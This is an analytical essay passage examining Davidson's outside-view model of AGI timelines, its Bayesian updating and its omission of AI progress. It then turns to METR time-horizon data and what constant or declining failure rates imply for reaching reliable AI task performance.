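Davidson responds to the reference class problem by arguing that several weak arguments, each using a different class, can together narrow the range even if none is convincing by itself. This is sound if the arguments have different flaws. Suppose four classes each gave an estimate that was typically wrong by a factor of three. If the errors were independent, the average of the four (on a logarithmic scale) would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.7, but averaging wouldn't help if all four shared the same error.

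However, only two of his classes, ambitious technologies and mathematical conjectures, give estimates. Averaging two independent estimates reduces a typical error from a factor of three to a factor of 2.2. The other two give only upper bounds, which can rule out high values but can't show how far below the bound the answer lies.

The classes also overlap. Steam power is on the list of ambitious technologies, and it was central to the industrial revolution, which is a natural choice for one of the two transformative developments. The bound from ten technologies under development relies on a judgement about how often transformative technologies arrive, which the historical record is also meant to show. The conjectures are the most independent of the four classes, but Davidson gives them the least weight.

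He says he tried to balance classes that could support high values with classes that could support low ones. This protects against one-sided selection, but it also makes a middling result likely whatever the true value is. If someone had left out the conjectures and added the ancient ambitions, the collection might have looked just as balanced but had a lower central value.

Davidson doesn't combine the figures with a formula. Instead he weighs them informally and settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a preference for the higher end. If he had to name one number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". Averaging his three estimates (1/50, 1/170 and 1/300) with equal weights would give a higher number by any common method:

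| Method | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 1/103 | 8.8% |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 1/137 | 7.4% |
| Average of the values of N | 1/173 | 6.3% |
| Davidson's judgement | 1/300 | 4.2% |

These averages count the ambitious technologies twice and ignore the upper bounds, so they aren't better estimates than Davidson's. But they show that 1/300 depends on favouring the conservative figure for that class over the other two estimates.

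The method of averaging matters much more when estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collected estimates of the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, not of when AGI will arrive. One class, based on an analogy with intelligent species, had estimates from less than one in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was 5.99%, while their weighted geometric mean was 0.0141%, about 425 times lower. Davidson's estimates are close enough together to avoid this problem, partly because he left out classes such as the ancient ambitions.

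Davidson's preferred range doesn't follow from the bounds either. Applied strictly, the lower bound of 1/3000 and the upper bound of 1/130 would allow forecasts from 0.52% to 7.7% for 2036. The aggressive upper bound of 1/300 would reduce the top of that range to 4.2%. His range runs from 1/1000, well above the lower bound, to 1/100, which is above both upper bounds. The supplement on ambitious technologies supports the 1/1000 limit with a further judgement, that the first-trial probability is "probably" higher than this. A probability of 1/1000 implies a 9% chance of AGI within a century of effort. Someone who thought 5% was reasonable would need 1/1900, which gives a forecast of 0.8% for 2036.

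## What the absence of AGI and the progress of AI can tell the model

Once a forecaster has chosen a first-trial probability in Davidson's model, the only observation that can change it is whether AGI exists. The model also uses the amount of research and compute that went into AI each year, but only to determine how many trials to count. Even if the best system of 2026 could do 90% of human cognitive work, the model would count that year as a failure, just as it counts 1957.

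### How little the failures show

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 failures lower the chance for the next year only to 1/364, because the forecaster expected them. She had given a probability of 299/363, or 82%, to there being no AGI by the end of 2020, so by Bayes' rule its absence can't raise her weight on any hypothesis by more than a factor of 1/0.82, or 1.21. For a forecaster who started at 1/1000, the failures had a probability of 94%, and the limit is 1.06. Under Laplace's rule, they had a probability of 1/65, and the limit is 65.

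Davidson therefore distrusts the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long and failed. A forecaster who gives the first trial a 1/1000 chance of success is already sceptical before any failures. The failures are much stronger evidence against a forecast that AGI would arrive early.

### Weights on several starting points

The weights that Davidson gave to the versions of his model, and revised after the failures, form a hyperprior. A forecaster who can't decide on one first-trial probability can use a hyperprior too. In a simple example, Davidson gives equal weights to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, with calendar-year trials from 1956:

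| First-trial probability | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 | 12% | 61% | 94% |
| Weight after 2020 | 7.4% | 36% | 56% |
| AGI by 2036 | 18% | 8.9% | 1.5% |

The forecaster's average forecast is 9.5% if she keeps the weights equal and 5.4% if she revises them after the failures. Revising the weights lowers the contribution of the 1/10 version by 4.7 percentage points, from 6.0 to 1.3. The other two versions gain weight, and their combined contribution rises by about 0.6 points.

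Davidson at first thought fixed weights might be better, but then found that they lead to contradictions. He imagines a red button and two equally likely theories about it. Under one, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and under the other, the button never makes one. Someone who never revises these weights gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, and therefore gives three silent presses in a row a probability of 42%. But that person also gives a 50% probability to the button never making a sound, so the probability of three silent presses should be at least 50%.

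Revising the weights has less effect when all the starting points are low. With equal initial weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, the two ends of Davidson's preferred range, the failures through 2020 shift the weights to 39% and 61%, which lowers the forecast from 5.2% to 4.4%. The weight on 1/1000 can't rise above 91% however many trials fail, because the two versions eventually give the next trial almost the same chance of success, so its result barely favours either. The choice between 1/100 and 1/1000 therefore has to rest on the reference classes.

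Mixing versions of the model with different first-trial probabilities also keeps the assumption of a constant chance per trial. Each version has a constant p and a prior over its value, and a weighted mixture of those priors is another prior over p. The earlier proof therefore still applies, and the hazard falls after every failure.

A mixture of versions that count different trials is less predictable. For example, Davidson initially gives equal weight to the calendar-year version and the evolution-based compute version with high spending. The evolution version gains weight, as it did in his central total, and the combined forecast rises from 13% to 14%.

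### If AGI may be impossible

All the constant-chance versions imply that AGI will arrive eventually if the trials never stop. A forecaster who doubts this can give some weight to the hypothesis that p is zero. Davidson thinks the weight should be fairly small, since human brains show that general intelligence can exist and most experts regard AGI as feasible. He tests a starting weight of 20%:

| First-trial probability, if AGI is possible | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/50 | 1/20 | 1/10 |
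|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036, no weight on impossibility | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% | 16% | 18% |
| AGI by 2036, 20% weight on impossibility | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Weight on impossibility after 2020 | 21% | 23% | 29% | 37% | 52% | 67% |

A forecaster who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10 ends up with a lower forecast for AGI than one who starts with 1/50. The first forecaster gave AGI an 88% chance of arriving by 2020 if it was possible, so when it didn't arrive, she concluded that it probably isn't possible.

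The formula shows where the forecast peaks. Let V be the number of virtual failures. By the end of 2020, "possible but not yet built" has a weight of 0.8 × V/(V + 64), and "impossible" still has 0.2. If AGI is possible, its chance of arriving in the next 16 years is 16/(V + 80). Multiplying this by the first weight, and dividing by the sum of the two weights, gives

12.8V / [(V + 80)(V + 12.8)].

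With the 20% weight on impossibility, the calendar-year forecast is at most 8.2%, which it reaches when V is 32 (a first-trial probability of 1/33). Laplace's rule, which gave 20% without that weight, now gives 1.1%.

Davidson finds such large shifts towards impossibility implausible, and treats them as a strong reason to reject first-trial probabilities above 1/20 and a weak reason to reject those above 1/100. This seems fair, because hardly anyone would decide that AGI was impossible just because the first 64 years of research hadn't produced it. Almost no one, then, can have believed that the first-trial probability was 1/10.

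At his preferred values, the possibility that AGI is impossible matters little. The fall from 4.2% to 3.2% at 1/300 may overstate its effect, because the weight on impossibility also lowers the chance of AGI within the first century from 25% to 20%. A forecaster who wants to keep the 25% has to raise the first-trial probability to about 1/221, and her forecast for 2036 is then 4.0%.

### What an average hides

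In the example with three starting points, 5.4% is the average of forecasts that range from 1.5% to 18%. A forecaster with a single first-trial probability of 1/217 would also give 5.4%. Joseph Halpern, the computer scientist who reviewed the report and wanted forecasters to keep several distributions, objects that averaging discards the difference between the two cases. He compares a coin known to be fair with a coin of unknown bias. A person would give heads a probability of one half for both coins, but she would be much more confident in that figure for the fair coin.

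The difference stays in the calculation because the forecaster keeps her weights and uses them in the next update. If there is still no AGI at the end of 2036, the forecaster with three starting points will put the chance of AGI in the following 16 years at 4.7%, and the one with a single starting point will put it at 5.1%. Somebody who acts on the 5.4% alone loses this information.

As in Davidson's example about investing in AI safety, this matters only to someone who doesn't maximize her average payoff. Halpern's own rule multiplies the regret from each choice under each distribution by that distribution's weight, and picks the choice whose largest weighted regret is smallest. As evidence concentrates the weight on one distribution, his rule comes to make the same choices as maximizing the average. For AGI this could take a very long time, since years of failure do little to distinguish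 1/100 from 1/1000.

Halpern also thought the model left out too much. He accepted the central figure as about as reasonable as any other single estimate, but said he wouldn't bet money on it. Among the omissions he saw were that a government might turn against AI research, or that one country might attack another that seemed close to a breakthrough. Either event would change the chance of success per trial, and Halpern suspected that ten clever people could think of many more. Davidson agreed that the report probably misses such factors and described it as one perspective among several.

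### Another year without AGI

The model also leaves out how close AI systems are to AGI and how quickly they are improving. Davidson lists this omission among the model's weaknesses and acknowledges that some people consider this evidence the most important.

In 2021 he thought this made the near-term forecasts too high. The AI systems of the time were far from being able to run a company or do scientific research, and he didn't expect them to get there within a few years, but the calendar-year version gave AGI a 1.4% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2025. He suggested that anyone who felt able to rule those years out should count them as failures in advance. Doing so cut his central forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

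Those five years have since passed. At the end of 2026, if no system has met Davidson's definition by then, there will have been 70 failed years, with 10 still to come before the end of 2036. The calendar-year version then gives

10/(299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379 = 2.6%.

The original forecast of 16/379 had the same denominator, because each year without AGI moves one trial from the future to the past and leaves the total unchanged. The forecast for 2036 therefore drops by 1/379, or about a quarter of a percentage point, every year, regardless of what AI systems learn to do.

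| No AGI by the end of | AGI by 2036, calendar years | AGI by 2036, research trials | AGI within the next 16 years, calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.22% |
| 2025 | 2.9% | 5.5% | 4.17% |
| 2026 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 4.16% |
| 2030 | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.11% |

(The research column assumes that the field keeps growing by 11% a year.)

The last column shows that the chance of AGI within the next 16 years hardly changed between 2020 and 2026, so the forecast for 2036 fell mostly because fewer years remain. The model therefore implies that almost nothing relevant happened in that period, even though the largest training runs covered nearly all of the conservative compute path to 2036 and AI systems became able to complete far longer tasks.

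Counting research or compute instead of years doesn't solve this problem, because the extra effort is then counted as more failed trials. Davidson also points out that the rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is itself a sign that earlier research went well. None of his trial definitions takes this into account.

The hermit is right to lower his forecast only slightly after another year without AGI, because he can't know whether that year's failures came close. Anyone who does know has much more information than the forecast uses.

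### Forecasts that use AI progress

A comparison that Epoch AI published in 2023 shows how far this information moves people. It covered five timeline models and five forecasts that people had made by judgment. Among the models, Epoch's staff gave the most weight to one by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy. She used brains and evolution as guides to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, and she estimated when a developer could afford it. Another model estimated the share of necessary insights that researchers had already reached and assumed that the rest would come at a steady pace.

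The judgment-based forecasts included those from an AI Impacts survey of 738 machine-learning researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus, and Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records in competitions.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Insights model | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Cotra's model | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
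| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |

(Epoch AI had to interpolate some of these figures.)

Davidson's and Cotra's models give nearly the same probability of AGI by 2030. By 2050, Cotra's probability is more than four times as high, because her model includes an estimate of the compute required and a date by which it may be affordable, while Davidson's assigns each further year slightly less probability than the one before.

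The forecasts don't all concern the same event. Cotra's is about transformative AI. Samotsvety's is about a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine, against a person in the top 5% who can consult experts. Neither requires AI to do virtually any cognitive task for what a human would cost, as Davidson's definition does. But these differences can't explain the whole gap. AI Impacts asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is at least as demanding as Davidson's definition of AGI, and the researchers it surveyed still gave a 40% chance by 2050.

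Epoch AI thinks the judgment-based forecasts are probably earlier because the forecasters relied on recent progress in machine learning. Samotsvety's own history supports this. The team's revised forecast had much earlier dates, in large part because members had shifted from outside-view models to models that use details of AI research.

However, including a measure of progress in a model doesn't necessarily make its forecast earlier. The insights model is built around such a measure, and it gives even later dates than Davidson's. It counts discoveries since 1945 and assumes they will continue at the same pace, so its forecast depends on how many insights AGI needs in total, which nobody knows. The pace could also slow if the easiest discoveries have already been made, or speed up if the field grows.

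Holden Karnofsky, whose 2016 estimate was the reason for choosing 2036, later made another forecast that drew on several of the models in the comparison. He again gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, with about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. His 2100 figure is more than three times Davidson's for AGI by that year.

The Metaculus forecast has since moved further from the model's. By late July 2026 it put the first general AI system in October 2032, seven years earlier than it had in 2022. Its definition is stricter than Davidson's in one respect and looser in others. A single system has to pass a long adversarial Turing test and be able to assemble a complicated model car, among other tasks, but it doesn't have to match the cost of human labour or do nearly every kind of cognitive work. Metaculus also had the earliest median of the five judgment-based forecasts in 2022,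 so it may not be typical of people who follow AI closely.

### Progress and the constant chance

A forecaster who replaces the constant chance with a Weibull or log-normal distribution still updates only on the absence of AGI, not on the progress of AI. The same is true of a forecaster who uses a conjunctive model without knowing which achievements are complete.

The conjunctive model does let us compare the two problems. Suppose AGI needs two achievements, and the chance of AGI in the first century is again 25%. If there is no AGI by the end of 2026, this model gives a 3.4% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 2.6% for a constant chance. Changing the assumption therefore multiplies the forecast by 1.3. But the 3.4% is an average of 5.6%, if one achievement is missing, and 0.3%, if both are. Learning that only one is missing would raise the forecast from 3.4% to 5.6%, while learning that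 both are missing would divide it by about eleven.

Even 5.6% leaves out most of the information an observer of AI would want to use. It accounts for one achievement being complete, but not for how close researchers are to the other.

A forecaster can also add evidence of progress directly, without deciding what AGI requires. The 2.6% probability of AGI by 2036 corresponds to odds of 10 to 369. Suppose she thinks recent progress is five times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Her odds become 50 to 369, a probability of 12%. A factor of ten gives 21%, and a factor of 37 gives about even odds.

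By comparison, replacing the constant chance with another smooth, spread-out distribution changed the original forecast by less than a factor of two, as long as the chance for the first century stayed the same. Even moderately informative evidence of progress would change the forecast by more than that. So for a forecast made in 2026, leaving out this evidence is a more serious fault than assuming a constant chance.

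The factors of five and ten are only examples, and choosing a real one is difficult. The forecaster has to judge how surprising the same progress would be if AGI were still decades away. AI has gone through booms before without producing AGI, and a system can reach the top score on a test while remaining poor at work the test doesn't cover. She also has to avoid double-counting. Part of the progress since 2020 came from larger training runs, and the compute version already gives her extra trials for those runs. If she starts from that version, only the progress beyond what she expected from the runs is new evidence.

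## A constant failure rate in forecasts from task length

AI forecasters often extrapolate time horizons, which measure how long a task an AI system can complete. The figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has called METR's data "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin quotes and disputes this judgement in *Against the METR graph*. An online post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year and takes this to suggest a median of three years until AGI.

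The most commonly reported figure is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so a forecaster also has to estimate how long agents will take to get from 50% to a higher success rate. The simplest assumption is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. This constant describes an AI system that already exists, unlike the one in Davidson's model, which was the chance of success per year or other unit of research.

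### How METR measures a horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Skilled people attempt each task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, so it uses an expert's estimate for those. Each AI agent attempts each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure.

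METR fits a curve to each agent's results. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, which amounts to

1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other parameter, β, controls how steeply that chance drops as tasks get longer. Setting the formula equal to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). The formula is an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length.

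All of these lengths measure how long the tasks take people. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), found that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

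### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant failure rate to the original paper's results on 170 tasks. If an agent gets through each minute of a task with probability q, it gets through t minutes with probability qᵗ. At the 50% horizon, T50, this equals one half, so the chance of success on a task of length t is

2^(−t/T50).

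The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The task length at which the chance of success is p is T50 × ln(p)/ln(1/2). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 times, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about 3 hours 13 minutes 80% of the time and tasks of about nine minutes 99% of the time.

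Ord's explanation resembles the forecasts that multiply together a probability for each required step. A long task consists of many small ones, and the agent has to succeed at all of them. The chance of success depends only on the total length, so an agent given six ten-minute tasks is as likely to succeed at all six as it is to complete a single one-hour task. If this is right, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

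Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they matched the data about as well as METR's curves, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it has one parameter instead of two. He did no formal comparison but said one was needed.

Human success rates on METR's tasks didn't fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give 0.4%. Ord's paper gives 6.25% because he halved the success rate with each doubling of task length instead of squaring it. He thought people might be better than AI models at correcting errors, but noted that the human results also combined people of different ability.

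### The gap between 50% and 80%

A constant failure rate predicts the same ratio of 0.32 between the 80% and 50% horizons for every agent. METR's estimates for four Claude models, all made by Anthropic, are lower:

| Agent | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio | Weibull shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent with a constant failure rate | | | 0.32 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 | 0.83 |
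| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 1 h 10 min | 11 h 59 min | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 06 min | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 | at most 0.69 |

The last column comes from fitting a Weibull curve through the two horizons. In this distribution, from the comparison of probability models, the hazard is proportional to a power of the time elapsed. The chance of success at length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the scale and k is the shape. The ratio of the two horizons is 0.32^(1/k), so it determines k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1. When k is 0.48, the rate drops by about 30% with each doubling of length.

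Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to all of METR's task results and got a shape below 1 for every AI model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9. The shape for people was 0.37. Ord found this convincing and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), withdrew the constant rate and gave about 0.6 as the typical shape for AI agents. Opus 4.5 puzzled him because the large gap between its 50% and 80% time horizons had led him to expect a shape close to the human one, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents. The 0.48 in the table uses only two points from METR's logistic curve, so it need not match an estimate from all the data.

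The logistic curve also affects the test. Both horizons come from one fitted curve, so their ratio depends only on its slope, β. METR's method can produce a ratio of 0.32, when β is about 1.22, but it tends to make the ratio too low. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when an agent fails a few of them, the best fit is a flatter curve, with a lower 80% horizon and a higher 50% horizon.

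METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. The 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, so the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from 0.10 to more than 0.2.

Errors in the human times also widen the gap between the two horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. After METR corrected for this noise, Opus 4.6's horizons became 1 hour 16 minutes and 7 hours 38 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. Three other curves with the same correction give ratios of 0.18 to 0.20, and leaving out the publicly available tasks raises the highest of these to 0.23.

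These are all still below 0.32. However, METR reports that reasonable alternative curves can lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons. If one curve did both for Opus 4.6, the ratio would be 0.30, close to what a constant rate predicts. Success probably falls off more slowly with length than Ord first proposed, but the 0.09 for Opus 4.5 likely exaggerates the difference.

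### Within one task or across many

Even a clear drop in the failure rate across METR's suite wouldn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Some tasks in the suite are easy for their length and others are hard, and the failure rate across such a mixture falls even if each task's own rate is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

METR's repeated runs show that a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon, six runs would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

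Retrying helps less when a model fails the same tasks each time. Seven independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 99% of the time. But retrying could not get GPT-5 much beyond two thirds of those tasks, because it failed the others in every run.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curves METR publishes don't determine how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, its logistic curve is exactly what tasks that each have a constant failure rate would produce, with different rates for different tasks. A failure rate that rises within every task could produce the same curve. Both Opus models in the table meet the condition on horizons, as does Mythos Preview.

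Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate is constant within tasks. If a task has a constant failure rate λ, one run of length t succeeds with probability e^(−λt), and two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt). A single run of a task twice as long with the same λ also succeeds with probability e^(−2λt). So if failure rates are constant within tasks, two runs at length t should both succeed as often as a single run at length 2t does. If the rate falls during a task, the matching single run is longer than 2t, and if the rate rises, it is shorter.

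Zhao found no AI model in METR's data for which that length was reliably above 2t. It was reliably below 2t for the five strongest models in the original suite, which suggests a rising failure rate. In the newer suite, nine of the ten strongest models gave the same result in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

Zhao's method assumes that runs are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a short one continued. The last assumption is doubtful, because a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. That alone could make the failure rate appear to rise. Researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths to distinguish this effect from a real rise.

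Forecasting reliability on METR's suite requires knowing how the success rate changes with task length, but not whether the cause lies within the tasks or in the mix of them.

### The delay in a forecast

Suppose horizons double every D months and the ratio between an agent's horizons stays the same. At any given task length, agents then reach a success rate of p later than they reach 50%, and the delay in months is

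D × log₂(T50/Tp),

where Tp is the horizon at success rate p. The task length drops out, so the delay is the same for an hour's work as for a month's. With a doubling time of four months:

| Curve | From 50% to 80% | From 50% to 90% | From 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 6.5 months | 11 months | 24 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.69 (upper limit for Mythos Preview) | 9.5 months | 16 months | 35 months |
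| Weibull, shape 0.6 (Ord's typical value) | 11 months | 18 months | 41 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.48 (Opus 4.5) | 14 months | 23 months | 51 months |
| Logistic, through the same two points for Opus 4.5 | 14 months | 22 months | 45 months |

Replacing the constant rate with the Opus 4.5 ratio adds about seven months to a forecast that requires 80% reliability and more than two years to one that requires 99%.

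Suppose the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours in May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, and kept doubling every four months. It would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in June 2027. Under a constant failure rate, agents would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in January 2028 and with 99% reliability in July 2029. With the Opus 4.5 ratio, these dates would be August 2028 and autumn 2031.

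The record so far is closer to the longer delays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Nine months later, Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and almost a year after Sonnet, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Anthropic's models therefore took between nine and twelve months to go from 50% to 80% on hour-long tasks. The 50% horizon was doubling about every three months then, so a constant failure rate would have implied a delay of about five months. METR changed its task suite during that year, so the comparison is approximate.

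The success rate a forecast should require of AI depends on what it is forecasting. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance at all. But 99% would be a strange requirement for AGI on these tasks, since METR's human testers succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under Davidson's definition, a system has to match people. People working in their own jobs, who know the code and the company, are presumably more reliable than METR's testers, so the relevant level lies between 50% and 99% and probably differs from one kind of work to another.

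### How far the delays can be trusted

The 99% column extrapolates well beyond what METR can measure. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. For Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes under a constant failure rate, seven seconds on the logistic curve and two and a half seconds on the Weibull curve.

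Those last two curves pass through the same 50% and 80% horizons. When Hamilton fitted each to the full data, they differed much more at the extremes, although each fit better for seven of the fourteen AI models he compared. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. At a doubling time of four months, a horizon takes 17 months to grow by a factor of twenty, and we can't tell from the data which curve is right. An agent may not even have a 99% horizon. If it fails one trivial task in fifty, for example through carelessness, it can't reach 99% however short the tasks are.

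Long tasks are also scarce. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and only five of those had measured human times. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. With an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, those limits would give ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon of 0.23 and 0.02, or delays of 8 and 23 months instead of 13.

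The delay formula has a different problem with short tasks, because it treats every doubling of task length as equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI agents than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. An agent's success rate therefore changes little between two and 30 minutes, and a small improvement can move its 80% horizon from one end of that range to the other. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is just inside the range.

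The doubling time may also change, and every delay would change in proportion. With the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, going from 50% to 80% reliability would take 11 months under a constant failure rate and 24 months at the Opus 4.5 ratio. Going from 50% to 99% would take 43 months and 89 months, respectively. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their compute on reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress.

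Growth may already be slower outside the test suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's data on its internal work that the 80% horizon for real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially while work that needed judgement lagged behind, which may explain the slower growth. When AI models designed new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

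There is also evidence that growth could speed up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate isn't a doubling time for horizons, but if it meant that horizons would double every two months instead of every four, the delay from 50% to 99% would be 12 months under a constant failure rate and 26 months at the Opus 4.5 ratio.
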